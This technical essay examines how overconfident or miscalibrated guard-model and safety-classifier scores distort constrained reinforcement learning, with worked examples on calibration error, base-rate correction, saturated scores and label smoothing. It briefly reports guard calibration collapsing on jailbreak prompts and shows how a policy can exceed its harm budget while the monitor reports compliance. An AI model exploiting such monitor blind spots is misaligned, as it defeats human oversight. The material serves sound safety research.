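*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) studied guard models, which are language models trained to classify a chatbot's prompts or replies as safe or unsafe. When the prompt was a single space, WildGuard gave a 99.5 per cent probability of "safe" and one version of Aegis-Guard gave 29.4 per cent. A blank prompt is harmless, so WildGuard's score is defensible, but the gap between the two models shows how much a score can depend on a model's default tendency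 to output "safe" or "unsafe". Replacing the space with the single word "unsafe" cut the first Llama Guard's probability of "safe" from 75.5 to 18.2 per cent.

Rewording can also overturn a confident verdict. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) used six guards to score paraphrases of chatbot replies. Of the replies that a guard gave at most a 0.25 probability of being safe, between 36 and 75 per cent had at least one paraphrase that the same guard classified as safe. Fewer than 1 per cent of the replies that a guard rated as confidently safe had a paraphrase that it classified as unsafe. These rates may be too high, because some paraphrases may have changed the meaning of the reply. A small language model checked for this, but on a standard test of sentence similarity, only 64 per cent of the pairs it accepted were close in meaning without an added filter on its confidence.

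### Balanced training sets

Training on equal numbers of harmful and safe examples, as Mujtaba and colleagues did, inflates the probabilities of harm by an amount that a developer can calculate. By Bayes' rule, the odds of harm are the odds before seeing the action, multiplied by how much more common such an action is among harmful cases than among safe ones. Balancing changes only the starting odds. Let b_train be the harmful share of the training set and b_policy the harmful share of the policy's actions. The corrected probability p′ then satisfies

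$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{b_{\text{policy}}/(1-b_{\text{policy}})}{b_{\text{train}}/(1-b_{\text{train}})}.$$

Taking logarithms turns the correction into a constant added to every logit:

$$z' = z + \log\frac{b_{\text{policy}}}{1-b_{\text{policy}}} - \log\frac{b_{\text{train}}}{1-b_{\text{train}}}.$$

If the training set is balanced but only 1 per cent of the policy's actions are harmful, correcting for the difference divides the odds of harm by 99 and lowers the logit by 4.6. A score of 0.5 then corresponds to a harm probability of 0.01, a score of 0.9 to 0.083, and a score of 0.99 to 0.5. If the classifier returns 0.5 for 1,000 actions it cannot tell apart, their total cost is 500, although only about ten are harmful.

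Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, trained a guard called LLaDA-Guard on 20,000 safe and 20,000 unsafe examples. Their formula for its probabilities assumes that the two classes are equally common, so anyone using those probabilities as a cost for a mostly safe policy would need to correct them for the lower share of unsafe outputs.

The correction assumes that the harmful actions in the classifier's training data resemble the policy's harmful actions, and that the safe actions in each are similar too. It fails if a developer filled the safe half of the data with examples chosen to look harmful, such as questions about killing mosquitoes. It also can't fix logits that are too large in magnitude, because it adds the same constant to all of them. That constant has to change as the policy trains, because the share of harmful actions falls as the policy learns to avoid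 harm.

### What studies of guard models found

Liu and colleagues tested nine guards on 12 datasets. They took the probability of whichever verdict the guard preferred as its confidence, sorted the predictions into 15 bins of equal width, and computed the expected calibration error, or ECE:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|,$$

where |B_m| is the number of predictions in bin m, N is the total, and acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. Across ordinary prompts, the average ECE ran from 14.4 per cent for WildGuard to 28.5 per cent for the first Llama Guard. Across replies, it ran from 11.4 to 28.0 per cent. The paper presents overconfidence as a general finding, but its appendix exempts three of the nine guards.

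Jailbreaks, which are prompts disguised to get past safeguards, made calibration on prompts much worse. The six guards that classify prompts had an average ECE of 21.1 per cent on ordinary prompts and 50.8 per cent on jailbreaks. Calibration on replies barely changed, with averages of 21.3 and 20.3 per cent. The figures for replies matter more here because the cost of a text policy depends on what it writes.

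A high ECE does not always mean overconfidence, because the formula ignores the sign of each gap between confidence and accuracy. On the jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an ECE of 34.9 per cent and an F1 score of 92.8 per cent. Because F1 counts both missed harm and false alarms, that score implies an error rate of at most 13.4 per cent. Overconfidence cannot add more to the ECE than the error rate, so if both figures are right, at least 21.5 points of the ECE came from underconfidence. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) also reports a signed gap, which is positive when confidence exceeds accuracy.

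Small samples also inflate ECE. The first Llama Guard had an ECE of 10.5 per cent on jailbroken replies from Llama 2 and 49.4 per cent on Solar's. These groups held only 69 and 45 replies, spread over 15 bins. A bin of three perfectly calibrated predictions at 90 per cent confidence has an average gap of 15 points between confidence and accuracy by chance alone. The 39-point difference between the two groups is probably too large to be noise, but small differences between groups of this size are weak evidence that calibration differs.

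Pinneri and Louizos measured their six guards on BeaverTails, a set of replies with human safety labels, and found ECEs from 4.7 to 48.3 per cent. They then trained each guard to give similar scores to paraphrases of the same reply. The ECE fell by 28 and 35 per cent in the two Llama Guard models, although the researchers claim improvements of up to 40 per cent in their abstract. In the two Granite Guardian models, which were the best calibrated before training, it rose from 4.7 to 8.9 per cent and from 8.7 to 12.7 per cent. The researchers infer a deep connection between consistency and calibration. A simpler explanation is that the training made scores less extreme, which helps only guards that were overconfident. Consistent with this, the correction that the researchers later fitted to the retrained Granite models made their scores more extreme.

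The setup affects these numbers too. For the larger ShieldGemma model on BeaverTails, Pinneri and Louizos report an ECE of 48 per cent and Lek and colleagues report 21 per cent.

Measurements from 2026 still show overconfidence. Hu used six general-purpose language models as moderators and had to divide their logits by between 2.7 and 9.0 to calibrate them. Four dedicated guard models were better calibrated, with an average ECE of 13 per cent on data outside their known training sets, compared with 20.5 per cent for the general-purpose models. Some of the confidence was unrelated to the content being judged. When Hu swapped the letters of the two answer options, OLMo 2 went from missing 80 per cent of the immoral actions in one dataset to flagging 73 per cent of the acceptable ones.

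Guards with the same ECE can make very different mistakes. In the tests by Lek and colleagues, Llama Guard 4 and NemoGuard had ECEs of 12.7 and 12.6 per cent, but their average cross-entropy losses were 1.69 and 0.50. Errors at extreme logits would explain the difference in loss, because a harmful reply with a logit of −20 adds 20 to the total loss, while a single prediction can add at most 1 to the total confidence gap. LLaDA-Guard, which Lek and colleagues developed themselves, had the lowest ECE of the 13 guards, at 8.75 per cent, and the lowest loss, at 0.33.

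*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) provides the clearest case of saturation. It examined a guard that writes out its reasoning before its verdict, and 99.8 per cent of the guard's scores were at 0 or 1, presumably because the written reasoning had already determined the verdict. With a threshold strict enough to flag only 1 per cent of harmless content, the guard retained about a tenth of its ability to detect harm. A guard that gave only a label had an ECE of 4.3 per cent. If the reasoning guard's probability were used as a cost, it would provide little more information than a yes-or-no verdict.

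### A test on the policy's own actions

All these figures describe filters on fixed benchmarks, but a developer who wants a cost function needs to know how the classifier scores the policy's own actions. Before constrained training begins, this requires sampling actions from the starting policy, keeping them out of the classifier's training data, and having people label them. The sample should keep the natural share of harmful actions, because balancing harmful and safe actions would bring back the base-rate error. For robots, it should also consist of whole runs that the classifier has never seen, because neighbouring steps in a run are nearly identical.

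Suppose a developer labels 10,000 such actions and finds that 100 are harmful. The table groups the 10,000 actions by the classifier's score for harm. The ECE is the sum of each row's share of the actions multiplied by the gap between the row's mean score and the fraction of its actions that were harmful. The row with the highest scores contributes 40/10,000 × 0.35, or 0.0014.

| Score for harm | Actions | Mean score | Harms implied by the scores | Harms found | Share harmful | Added to ECE |
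| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 0.1 | 9,800 | 0.001 | 9.8 | 49 | 0.005 | 0.0039 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 100 | 0.25 | 25 | 15 | 0.15 | 0.0010 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 60 | 0.70 | 42 | 12 | 0.20 | 0.0030 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 40 | 0.95 | 38 | 24 | 0.60 | 0.0014 |
| All | 10,000 | 0.0115 | 114.8 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.0093 |

Of the 100 harmful actions, 49 have scores below 0.1, where harm is five times as common as the scores imply. The ECE is still only 0.0093, which looks excellent next to the guards' figures. A classifier that returned 0 for every action would miss all the harm and have an ECE of 0.01. The average cost of 0.0115 is also close to the true rate of 0.01, because overestimates in the upper rows offset the underestimate in the lowest.

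A reliability diagram plots each row as a point, with the mean score on the horizontal axis and the share harmful on the vertical axis. Points on the diagonal are calibrated, and points above it show underestimated harm. Diagrams for guard models usually plot confidence in the chosen verdict instead, which puts scores of 0.02 and 0.98 in the same bin. This mixes misses with false alarms, which have opposite effects on a cost. On linear axes, the lowest point in this example would be too close to the corner for readers to see that it is off the diagonal, but logarithmic axes make the factor of five visible.

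The Brier score is the average squared difference between score and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i-y_i)^2.$$

Unlike ECE, the Brier score also improves when a classifier separates harmful actions from safe ones. In the example it is about 0.0102, slightly worse than the 0.0099 of a classifier that returns 0.01 for everything. The average cross-entropy loss is worth reporting too, because the 49 misses in the lowest row account for about two-thirds of it.

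### Errors among the safest scores

Equal-width bins put 98 per cent of the example's actions in one group. Equal-mass bins, which each hold the same number of actions, would split that group. Hu reports both kinds, and *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) uses equal-mass bins for its predictions of collision risk. Suppose the 5,000 actions with the lowest scores have an average score of 0.0001 and include 20 harmful ones, while the next 4,800 average 0.0019 and include 29. The average scores differ by a factor of 19, but the rates of harm, 0.4 and 0.6 per cent, differ by a factor of only 1.5, so the classifier barely separates safer actions from riskier ones at this end of the scale.

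A histogram of the logits, drawn separately for harmful and safe actions, shows how far the logits of harmful actions extend into the range typical of safe ones. Probabilities of 0.001 and 0.000001 fall in the same bar of an ordinary histogram, but their logits are about −7 and −14. Having many very negative logits is not in itself a fault, since most actions may really be that safe. The developer should save the logits during testing, because bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, rounds every probability above about 0.998 to 1.

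The developer needs two error rates for the low scores. The first is the share of low-scoring actions that are harmful (0.5 per cent in the example), which the developer compares with their mean score. The second is the share of all harmful actions that receive a low score (49 per cent). Lek and colleagues report an "overconfident error rate", the share of all examples on which a guard is wrong with over 90 per cent confidence. That rate would be only 0.65 per cent here, because the many correctly scored safe actions lower it, as they do the ECE.

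Hu's results show the same dilution in a real model. OLMo 2 had the lowest overall ECE of the five ranked models, at 12.7 per cent, yet it missed 54 per cent of the harmful items. Its ECE was 31.0 per cent on harmful items and 6.3 per cent on benign ones. Half of Hu's items were harmful. If only 1 per cent had been, and the model had behaved the same way within each class, its overall ECE would have been at most 6.6 per cent. Hu also compared the models on an error measure that adds false alarms and misses in proportion to how often they occur. OLMo 2 had the lowest error on this measure when 5 per cent or less of the content was harmful.

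Measuring the low end takes many labels. If the developer labels all 200 actions that score above 0.1 but only a random 1,000 of the other 9,800, about five harmful actions will turn up in that sample. That count is compatible with anything from about 16 to 114 harmful actions among the 9,800. If none turn up among n labels, the harm rate is below roughly 3/n with 95 per cent confidence, so showing that it is under one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 labels, all of them safe. The labels also have to be very accurate. Annotators who wrongly mark one safe action in 200 as harmful would produce about 49 false cases in the lowest row, as many as the real ones, so each harmful label there needs to be checked again.

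## What overconfident costs do to the policy

Constrained training uses the cost in two steps. The multiplier step compares the average cost with the budget, so it depends on the level of the scores. The policy step compares actions with one another, so it depends on the differences between scores. If the level is too low, the policy exceeds the budget without anyone noticing. If the differences shrink, the policy step loses the signal that favors safer actions. Saturated scores can cause both problems.

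### Three actions and one budget

Suppose a delivery robot chooses one of three actions on each trip. Action A earns a reward of 1.0 and causes harm with probability 0.02, B earns 1.5 with probability 0.10, and C earns 2.0 with probability 0.40. The budget is an average of 0.06 harms per trip. With the true probabilities as costs, the best policy splits trips equally between A and B, which earns an average of 1.25 and uses the whole budget. Moving a trip from A to B adds 0.5 to the reward and 0.08 to the expected harm, so λ settles at 0.5/0.08, or 6.25. The reward minus λ times the harm probability is then 0.875 for both A and B, and −0.5 for C.

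The table compares this with the best policy under three sets of wrong scores.

| Scores for A, B and C | Best policy | Reward | Measured cost | True rate of harm | λ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02, 0.10, 0.40 (true) | 50% A, 50% B | 1.25 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 6.25 |
| 0, 0.08, 0.38 (all too low by 0.02) | 25% A, 75% B | 1.38 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 6.25 |
| 0.06, 0.06, 0.40 (A and B tied) | 100% B | 1.50 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 1.47 or more |
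| 0.001, 0.003, 0.997 (saturated) | 94% B, 6% C | 1.53 | 0.06 | 0.117 | 0.50 |

When every score is too low by the same amount, the differences between scores are still correct, and so is λ. The policy takes B too often, but a developer who discovers the error can correct for it by lowering the budget to 0.04.

The problem is harder to fix when the classifier gives A and B the same score. A score of 0.06 for both is calibrated for a policy that uses them equally, but B earns more reward at the same cost, so the policy stops using A. Changing the budget does not reverse this, because B has the higher penalized reward at every value of λ.

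The saturated classifier ranks the three actions correctly but scores A and B only 0.002 apart. The policy chooses C on about 6 per cent of trips and B on the rest. Its measured cost is 0.06, but it causes harm on about 11.7 per cent of trips, almost twice the budget. Most of that harm comes from B, which the classifier scores close to zero. The inflated score for C reduces the harm. If the classifier had scored C correctly at 0.40, the policy would have chosen it on 14 per cent of trips and caused harm on 14.3 per cent.

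The training log shows no problem, because the measured cost meets the budget. λ therefore stays at 0.50, about a twelfth of its correct value, and a developer might conclude that the robot gives up very little reward for safety. Raising λ to 6.25 by hand would eliminate C, but the robot would still take B on every trip, since A becomes the better choice only when λ passes 250. Tightening the budget to 0.01 would lower the true rate of harm only to 0.102. A budget of 0.002 would restore the even split between A and B, but to set it the developer would have to know both scores to within a fraction of a thousandth.

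*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) identifies underestimated costs as a key factor in violations during constrained training. It studies errors in the safety critic, not in a classifier. Its method stores the unsafe states the agent has visited and adds an extra cost when the agent returns to similar ones. If a classifier supplies the costs, this can help only with states the classifier has recognised as unsafe, so it would not have raised the cost of B.

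### When safe actions score near 1

Overconfidence can also make the cost too high. Suppose the classifier rates anything close to a person as dangerous, scoring A at 0.95, B at 0.97 and C at 0.997, while the true risks stay the same. No mixture of the three can meet a budget of 0.06. With a step size of 0.5, λ rises by at least 0.445 at every update, without limit. The reward soon has almost no effect on the policy, which settles on A because it has the lowest score. The robot earns 1.0 instead of 1.25 and causes a third of the harm that its owner would have accepted.

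The result is worse if the robot can also stay still, for no reward and a score of 0. The best policy then stays still on 94 per cent of trips and takes C on the other 6 per cent. All three useful actions have about the same score, so the policy uses its small allowance on C, which has the highest reward but is also the most harmful. Its average reward is 0.12. A chatbot can do the equivalent of staying still by refusing to answer.

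Correcting the classifier does not undo this quickly. The measured cost cannot fall below zero, so λ can drop by at most the step size times the budget, or 0.03, per update. After 100 updates with the inflated scores, λ would be above 44. Bringing it back to 6.25 would take more than 1,200 updates, even if the robot caused no harm during that time.

### Gradients that pass through the classifier

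Some algorithms improve an action by asking how a small change in it would change the cost. Many motion planners do this directly. DDPG, a reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous actions such as steering angles, does it through its critics. If the cost is the probability p = σ(z), the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial a} = p(1-p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial a}.$$

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.0099 at p = 0.99 and 0.000999 at p = 0.999. It takes the same small values at p = 0.01 and p = 0.001. A change in steering that moves the logit by a given amount therefore changes the cost about 250 times less at p = 0.999 than at p = 0.5. A larger λ scales up every cost gradient equally, so it cannot correct the imbalance.

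Overconfidence also makes the cost steeper at the boundary and flatter away from it. Multiplying all the logits by four makes the slope of the cost four times as large at a logit of 0, but almost 80 times smaller where the original logit was −2. The planner therefore gets almost no guidance until it is close to the boundary, and then gets a sudden, strong push.

*Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning* (Ravula and Ramesh, 2026) describes a planner with this problem. A seven-joint robot arm had to reach a target without touching a cylindrical obstacle. The planner followed the gradient of a loss that included −log(1 − p), where p was a collision classifier's output, softened by dividing the logit by three. The gradient of this term scales with p instead of p(1 − p), so it is strong when the classifier predicts a collision but still nearly zero when the arm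 is well clear of the obstacle. Ravula and Ramesh report that the planner got stuck in poor solutions as a result.

Ravula and Ramesh replaced the classifier with a control barrier function, which is a learned safety score with no upper or lower limit, and added a rule that limits how much of the safety margin one step can use up. The new planner succeeded in 75.6 per cent of trials with a fixed obstacle, compared with 63.6 per cent for the best of 35 classifier settings. Because the rule and the score changed together, the result doesn't show that better gradients alone caused the gain. When the obstacles varied in size and position, the new planner succeeded in only 33.0 per cent of trials, compared with 70.5 per cent for the original classifier planner under matching conditions. Ravula and Ramesh attribute the drop partly to training data from a planner that ignored obstacles.

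Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, isolated the effect of smoothness more cleanly. Their robot arm had to lift an open bag of sweets without spilling any. A filter sampled thousands of possible actions, kept those allowed by a safety value learned from a classifier of failed and safe states, and picked the one closest to the robot's intended action. In a simulated car, a classifier of this kind gave all the sampled actions similarly high safety values, so the filter could not separate the riskier actions from the safer ones.

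Nakamura and colleagues then trained the classifier with a penalty that keeps its slope moderate between safe and failed examples and needs no extra labels. In the car simulation, the largest jump in the classifier's output from one step to the next fell from 1.2 to 0.17, with almost no change in accuracy. On the real arm, the filter completed 38 per cent of lifts without the penalty and 80 per cent with it. Both versions stalled in the remaining lifts, and neither spilled anything. Each version had 60 trials, and most of the gain came from one of three starting positions, where success went from none of 20 trials to all 20.

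This filter ranks sampled actions instead of following gradients, so the experiment shows that saturation can damage rankings as well as gradients. Nakamura and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how abruptly the safety value can change, proportional to how abruptly the classifier's output changes. The proof shows only that a smooth classifier is sufficient for a smooth value, although they present it as showing that one is necessary.

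### Sampled actions with equal scores

Policy-gradient algorithms such as PPO do not differentiate the classifier, so the factor p(1 − p) does not affect them. They sample actions, score them, and make the ones that did better than average more likely. For costs, the usual comparison is the cost advantage, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, defines as the expected total cost after an action minus the expected total cost from that state:

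$$A_C(s,a) = Q_C(s,a) - V_C(s).$$

A policy can learn from verdicts of 0 and 1 in this way, provided that its samples include both.

If every sampled action has the same score, all the cost advantages are zero and the sample gives the policy no safety signal. The rewards may still differ, so the update favours the actions with the highest reward. Suppose an algorithm compares eight replies to each prompt and the classifier flags one reply in 100, independently. About 92 per cent of the groups will then contain no flagged reply, a share that developers can track during training. Equal scores do no damage if the replies are equally safe, but if the true risks are 0.02 and 0.10, the policy will move towards the riskier reply whenever it has the higher reward.

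Tiny differences in cost between actions have almost no effect on the policy. In the three-action example with saturated scores, choosing A over B lowers the cost by 0.002. At a λ of 0.50, this reduces the penalty by 0.001, while the reward falls by 0.5.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves a general version of this for learned rewards. If a reward model gives the starting policy's outputs nearly equal scores, both the learned reward and the true reward improve slowly, however accurate the model is. The same model can give widely spread scores to one policy's outputs and nearly equal scores to another's. A cost enters the policy step as a negative reward, so the argument should also apply to costs when the reward term is nearly constant too. The argument implies that a classifier that separated actions well at the start of training may stop doing so once the policy mostly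 takes actions that score near 0.

Rescaling scores within a group of answers, as some algorithms do, creates another problem. GRPO, which is common in language-model training, samples several answers to a prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) adds costs to GRPO and shows that it matters whether rewards and costs are combined before or after rescaling. For example, four answers might have rewards of 1, 2, 1 and 2 and costs of 0, 0, 1 and 1. If the algorithm computes r − λc before rescaling, where λ is the weight on harm, a reward difference of 1 becomes 1.41 when λ is 1 but only 0.20 when λ is 10. Raising λ therefore reduces the reward's influence by a factor of about seven, in addition to increasing the penalty as intended.

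To solve this, the paper standardises rewards and costs separately before combining them, and reports that this made λ more stable. Its costs are verdicts of 0 or 1. If the costs were probabilities, separate standardisation would put two answers that score 0.001 and 0.003 as far apart as two that score 0 and 1. This would restore the lost preference for A over B, but it would also turn random variation among safe answers into a strong training signal.

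### Success classifiers that gave no signal

Researchers met this problem earlier with classifiers used as rewards. *MURAL* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that learn from examples of a finished task, such as pictures of an open door. A classifier learns to separate these examples from the states the agent has visited, and its estimated probability of success becomes the reward. Early in training, the agent has not come close to succeeding, so the two groups are easy to separate. A classifier trained to convergence can draw a sharp boundary anywhere between them and give every visited state a probability near zero. The agent then can't tell from the reward which direction leads to the goal.

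Weight decay, which penalises large network weights, and early stopping both make the scores less extreme, but a smoother score can still rank states wrongly. Li and colleagues show that, in a small maze, these methods can produce a smooth reward that leads the agent into a dead end. This is a single example and does not measure how often regularisation misleads the agent.

MURAL's alternative is called conditional normalised maximum likelihood. To score a state s, it trains one classifier with s added to the data as a success (θ₁) and another with s added as a failure (θ₀). It then compares how well each could fit the label it was given:

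$$r(s) = \frac{p_{\theta_1}(1\mid s)}{p_{\theta_1}(1\mid s)+p_{\theta_0}(0\mid s)}.$$

If s closely resembles many known failures, θ₁ will struggle to call it a success. With fitted probabilities of 0.05 for success and 0.99 for failure, the reward is 0.048. If s is unlike anything in the data, both classifiers can fit their label easily and the reward is close to 0.5. When each state has its own separate parameter, the formula reduces to

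$$r(s) = \frac{G(s)+1}{N(s)+G(s)+2},$$

where G(s) counts the state's appearances among the success examples and N(s) counts the agent's visits. An unseen state gets 0.5, and one that the agent has visited 98 times without success gets 0.01.

Training two classifiers for every state is too slow, so MURAL prepares a network in advance that can approximate each classifier with a single gradient step. In seven simulated tasks, including mazes, robot arms and a robot hand, MURAL learned faster than an earlier method that used a standard success classifier. Performance was much worse without the preparation step.

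This method would not work unchanged for a safety classifier. A reward of 0.5 for an unfamiliar state encourages the agent to explore it, whereas a cost of 0.5 discourages the agent from entering it. With a budget of 0.06, the agent could take very few unfamiliar actions, so it would struggle to collect the data that might show they are safe.

### Critics that overestimate on purpose

Some researchers deliberately overestimate costs to reduce accidents. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) train a safety critic to overestimate the probability of failure. An added term in the critic's loss raises its estimates for actions the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions already in the data. The agent samples actions from its policy until one has an estimated risk below a threshold. If none of 100 samples does, it takes the action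 with the lowest estimate. In five simulated environments, Bharadhwaj and colleagues report up to 50 per cent fewer catastrophic failures during training than with earlier methods.

Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe But Not Sorry*, argue that this caution flattens the cost. If the critic raises its estimates across large areas, an unfamiliar but harmless action can look as risky as a dangerous one. They also warn that when λ is high, the critic can come to mark nearly every action as unsafe. Their alternative, the Uncertain Safety Critic, raises its estimates mainly where it has little relevant data. For each action it computes

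$$u = g^\top\Big(\sum_i g_i g_i^\top + \delta I\Big)^{-1} g,$$

where g shows how the critic's estimate for that action would change with each of its parameters, the gᵢ are the same quantities for the other examples in the batch, and δI is a small term that keeps the matrix invertible. The value u is large when few other examples constrain the parameters that matter for this action. The critic weights its caution by log(1 + u), and doubles the weight if the predicted cost is above the batch average.

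A further step moves the most uncertain estimates towards an average of costs from nearby, better-understood examples, giving closer ones more weight and limiting the size of the change. As printed, the formula appears to average the costs of single steps, although the critic predicts a total over many steps. If the code does the same, this step would tend to pull estimates down. In the reported experiments, leaving it out raised costs in all six tasks, so it seems to help in practice.

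Bethell and colleagues report that their critic reduced error in the cost gradient by about 83 per cent. They also report about 40 per cent fewer safety violations than DDPG with no safety mechanism. In one task, where a simulated car has to press the right button and avoid hazards, the average cost fell from 9.50 to 6.01. The new critic was no safer there than an ordinary safety critic, which had a cost of 5.96, or a conservative one, at 5.57. But it earned a higher reward, 6.38 compared with 5.12 for the ordinary critic and 5.48 for the conservative one.

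The 83 per cent figure comes from a single task, in which the new critic's squared gradient error was 0.10 and an ordinary critic's was 0.58. The conservative critic's error was 1.95, which supports the claim that deliberate overestimation distorts the gradient. However, the conservative critic also reproduced the contrast between safe and hazardous areas most accurately of the three, which fits the claim less well. Bethell and colleagues attribute this to its uniform inflation of the cost, but adding the same amount everywhere would leave the contrast unchanged.

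The new critic did not reliably keep the agents within the cost limit. Their average cost during training exceeded the limit in four of the six tasks, though in one case by only 1 per cent. When the researchers ran the trained agents ten more times, the average cost in the three hardest driving tasks was between 13.6 and 20.2, compared with a limit of 5. The costs varied widely between runs, so these averages are imprecise.

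In the harder button task from the same tests, the agent with an ordinary safety critic had a cost of zero but never completed the task, so low cost alone does not show that a policy is good. The agent with the conservative critic succeeded in 80 per cent of runs, at a cost of 14.1, and the agent with the new critic succeeded in every run, at a cost of 13.6. The simulator supplied the true costs throughout, so these figures do not include the effect of any errors from a learned classifier.

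### When a cost of 0 or 1 is correct

Extreme scores are sometimes right. Suppose action B is harmful only when someone is in the corridor, which happens on one trip in ten, and the robot's camera can see the person. The correct cost of B is then 1 on those trips and 0 on the others. A policy that takes A when the corridor is occupied and B when it is empty earns 1.45 and causes harm on 0.2 per cent of trips. That is more reward and less harm than the policy could achieve if B always scored 0.10.

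Smoothing such scores makes them less accurate. If the developer replaced 0 and 1 with 0.05 and 0.95, a policy that made only harmless trips would still use five-sixths of the 0.06 budget. No policy could meet a budget of 0.04, so λ would rise without limit.

A policy can still learn when every cost is 0 or 1. Bharadhwaj and colleagues use a cost of 1 for a catastrophic failure, which ends the run, and 0 for everything else, so the expected total cost is the probability that a run ends in failure. They point out that this probability changes continuously with the policy, even though each cost is 0 or 1. Taking a harmful action slightly less often lowers the expected cost slightly, so a policy-gradient algorithm can still improve the policy.

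*SB-TRPO* (2025) goes further and argues that any budget above zero is wrong for tasks where no violation is acceptable. The three-action example partly supports this view, since a policy slightly under budget can use the remainder on an action as dangerous as C. But a zero budget cannot work with a sigmoid probability, which is never exactly 0, so the cost must be a binary safe-or-unsafe label, and that label must be correct. *SB-TRPO* also reports that existing methods for strict constraints often learn slowly and earn little reward.

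Whether extreme costs are justified depends on what the classifier can observe. If the person in the corridor is out of the camera's view, the correct score for B is 0.10 on every trip, and a score of 0.003 is an error even though nine trips in ten end safely. A calibration test on labelled trips can distinguish justified extreme scores from overconfident ones.

A gradient-based planner may need a graded score even when the outcome is certain. Whether a robot arm touches a cylinder depends only on their positions, so the correct cost is 0 or 1, but that cost gives the planner no gradient to follow. Ravula and Ramesh used their barrier function to steer the arm and an exact geometric check to count collisions. A developer can likewise use a graded score to guide the search and a calibrated probability or a reliable yes-or-no classification to measure cost against the budget.

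## Dropout and label smoothing

During training, label smoothing softens the classifier's labels and dropout switches off random units of its network. Both can reduce overconfidence, although most of the evidence comes from image recognition and translation. Scores from a classifier trained with label smoothing also need a correction before they can serve as a cost, because they would otherwise penalize the policy for harmless actions.

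### Targets of 0.05 and 0.95

Label smoothing mixes each label y with the value 0.5. With a mixing weight α between 0 and 1, the new target is

$$\tilde y = (1-\alpha)\,y + \frac{\alpha}{2}.$$

At α = 0.1, the target is 0.95 for a harmful example and 0.05 for a safe one. The slope of the loss with respect to the logit is the output minus the target, so for a harmful example it reaches zero at a finite logit of log(0.95/0.05), or 2.94. At a logit of 2 the slope is −0.07, so training raises the logit, and at a logit of 5 the slope is +0.043, so training lowers it. With a hard label of 1, training would keep raising the logit in both cases.

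Now suppose that a share p of the examples that look identical to the classifier are harmful. If the classifier returns q for all of them, the average slope is

$$q - \Big[p\Big(1-\frac{\alpha}{2}\Big) + (1-p)\frac{\alpha}{2}\Big],$$

which is zero when

$$q = (1-\alpha)\,p + \frac{\alpha}{2}.$$

Label smoothing moves the classifier's ideal output away from the true probability of harm and toward 0.5. At α = 0.1, a true risk of 0.2 gives an ideal output of 0.23, a risk of 0.001 gives 0.0509, and all ideal outputs lie between 0.05 and 0.95.

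### A charge for every harmless step

At a cost of 0.05 per harmless step, a run of 100 harmless steps costs 5. If one of the 100 steps is harmful, the run costs 99 × 0.05 + 0.95, or 5.9, when the true count is 1. Under a budget of 0.5 harms per run, even a perfectly safe policy costs ten times the limit, so λ rises without end.

One repair is to invert the formula and use

$$p = \frac{q-\alpha/2}{1-\alpha}$$

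as the cost. This works well only if the classifier is accurate near its floor. If it gives harmless actions an average of 0.055 instead of 0.05, the corrected cost of 100 harmless steps is 0.56, which is more than the whole budget. Some corrected costs will also be slightly negative, and cutting those off at zero keeps the positive errors while discarding the negative ones. If the scores of harmless actions scatter around 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.01, the cut-off adds about 0.44 to the cost of 100 steps.

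The other repair leaves the scores alone and moves the budget. For runs of exactly T steps without discounting, the new budget is

$$d' = (1-\alpha)\,d + \frac{\alpha T}{2},$$

or 5.45 in the example. This fails when the policy can influence how long a run lasts. A robot that causes one harm and ends its run at step 40 pays 39 × 0.05 + 0.95, or 2.9, whereas a robot that finishes all 100 steps safely pays 5. The shorter run looks safer. The policy step has the same bias, since at a λ of 10 every harmless step costs the robot 0.5 of reward. Inverting the formula removes the constant from each step, so it is the better choice wherever runs can end early.

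A developer can also avoid most of the problem by mixing the labels with the share of harmful actions in the training data instead of 0.5. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) mentions an earlier variant of this kind that suits unbalanced classes. If 1 per cent of the training actions are harmful, the developer can mix with 0.01, which at α = 0.1 gives targets of 0.001 and 0.901. A run of 100 harmless steps then costs 0.1, and a run with one harmful step costs 1.0. The overcharge grows again if the policy becomes much safer than the training data, but from a far lower level.

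### What smoothing leaves unchanged

The ideal output is a straight-line function of the true risk. It keeps actions in the same order and shrinks every difference in risk between them by the same factor, 1 − α. Once the developer has corrected the budget, λ settles at a higher value that offsets the shrinkage. In the delivery-robot example, it would settle at 6.94 instead of 6.25, and the robot would behave the same way.

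Algorithms that standardise costs within a group of answers remove both the shift and the scale. Some algorithms subtract the group average but don't divide by the standard deviation, so they remain sensitive to scale. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), which trains language models to answer only when they are confident enough, takes this approach and notes that multiplying all rewards by one constant scales all the centred advantages equally. Smoothing that shrinks a cost by 10 per cent likewise shrinks all its centred advantages by 10 per cent, and adjusting λ can restore the cost's weight against the reward.

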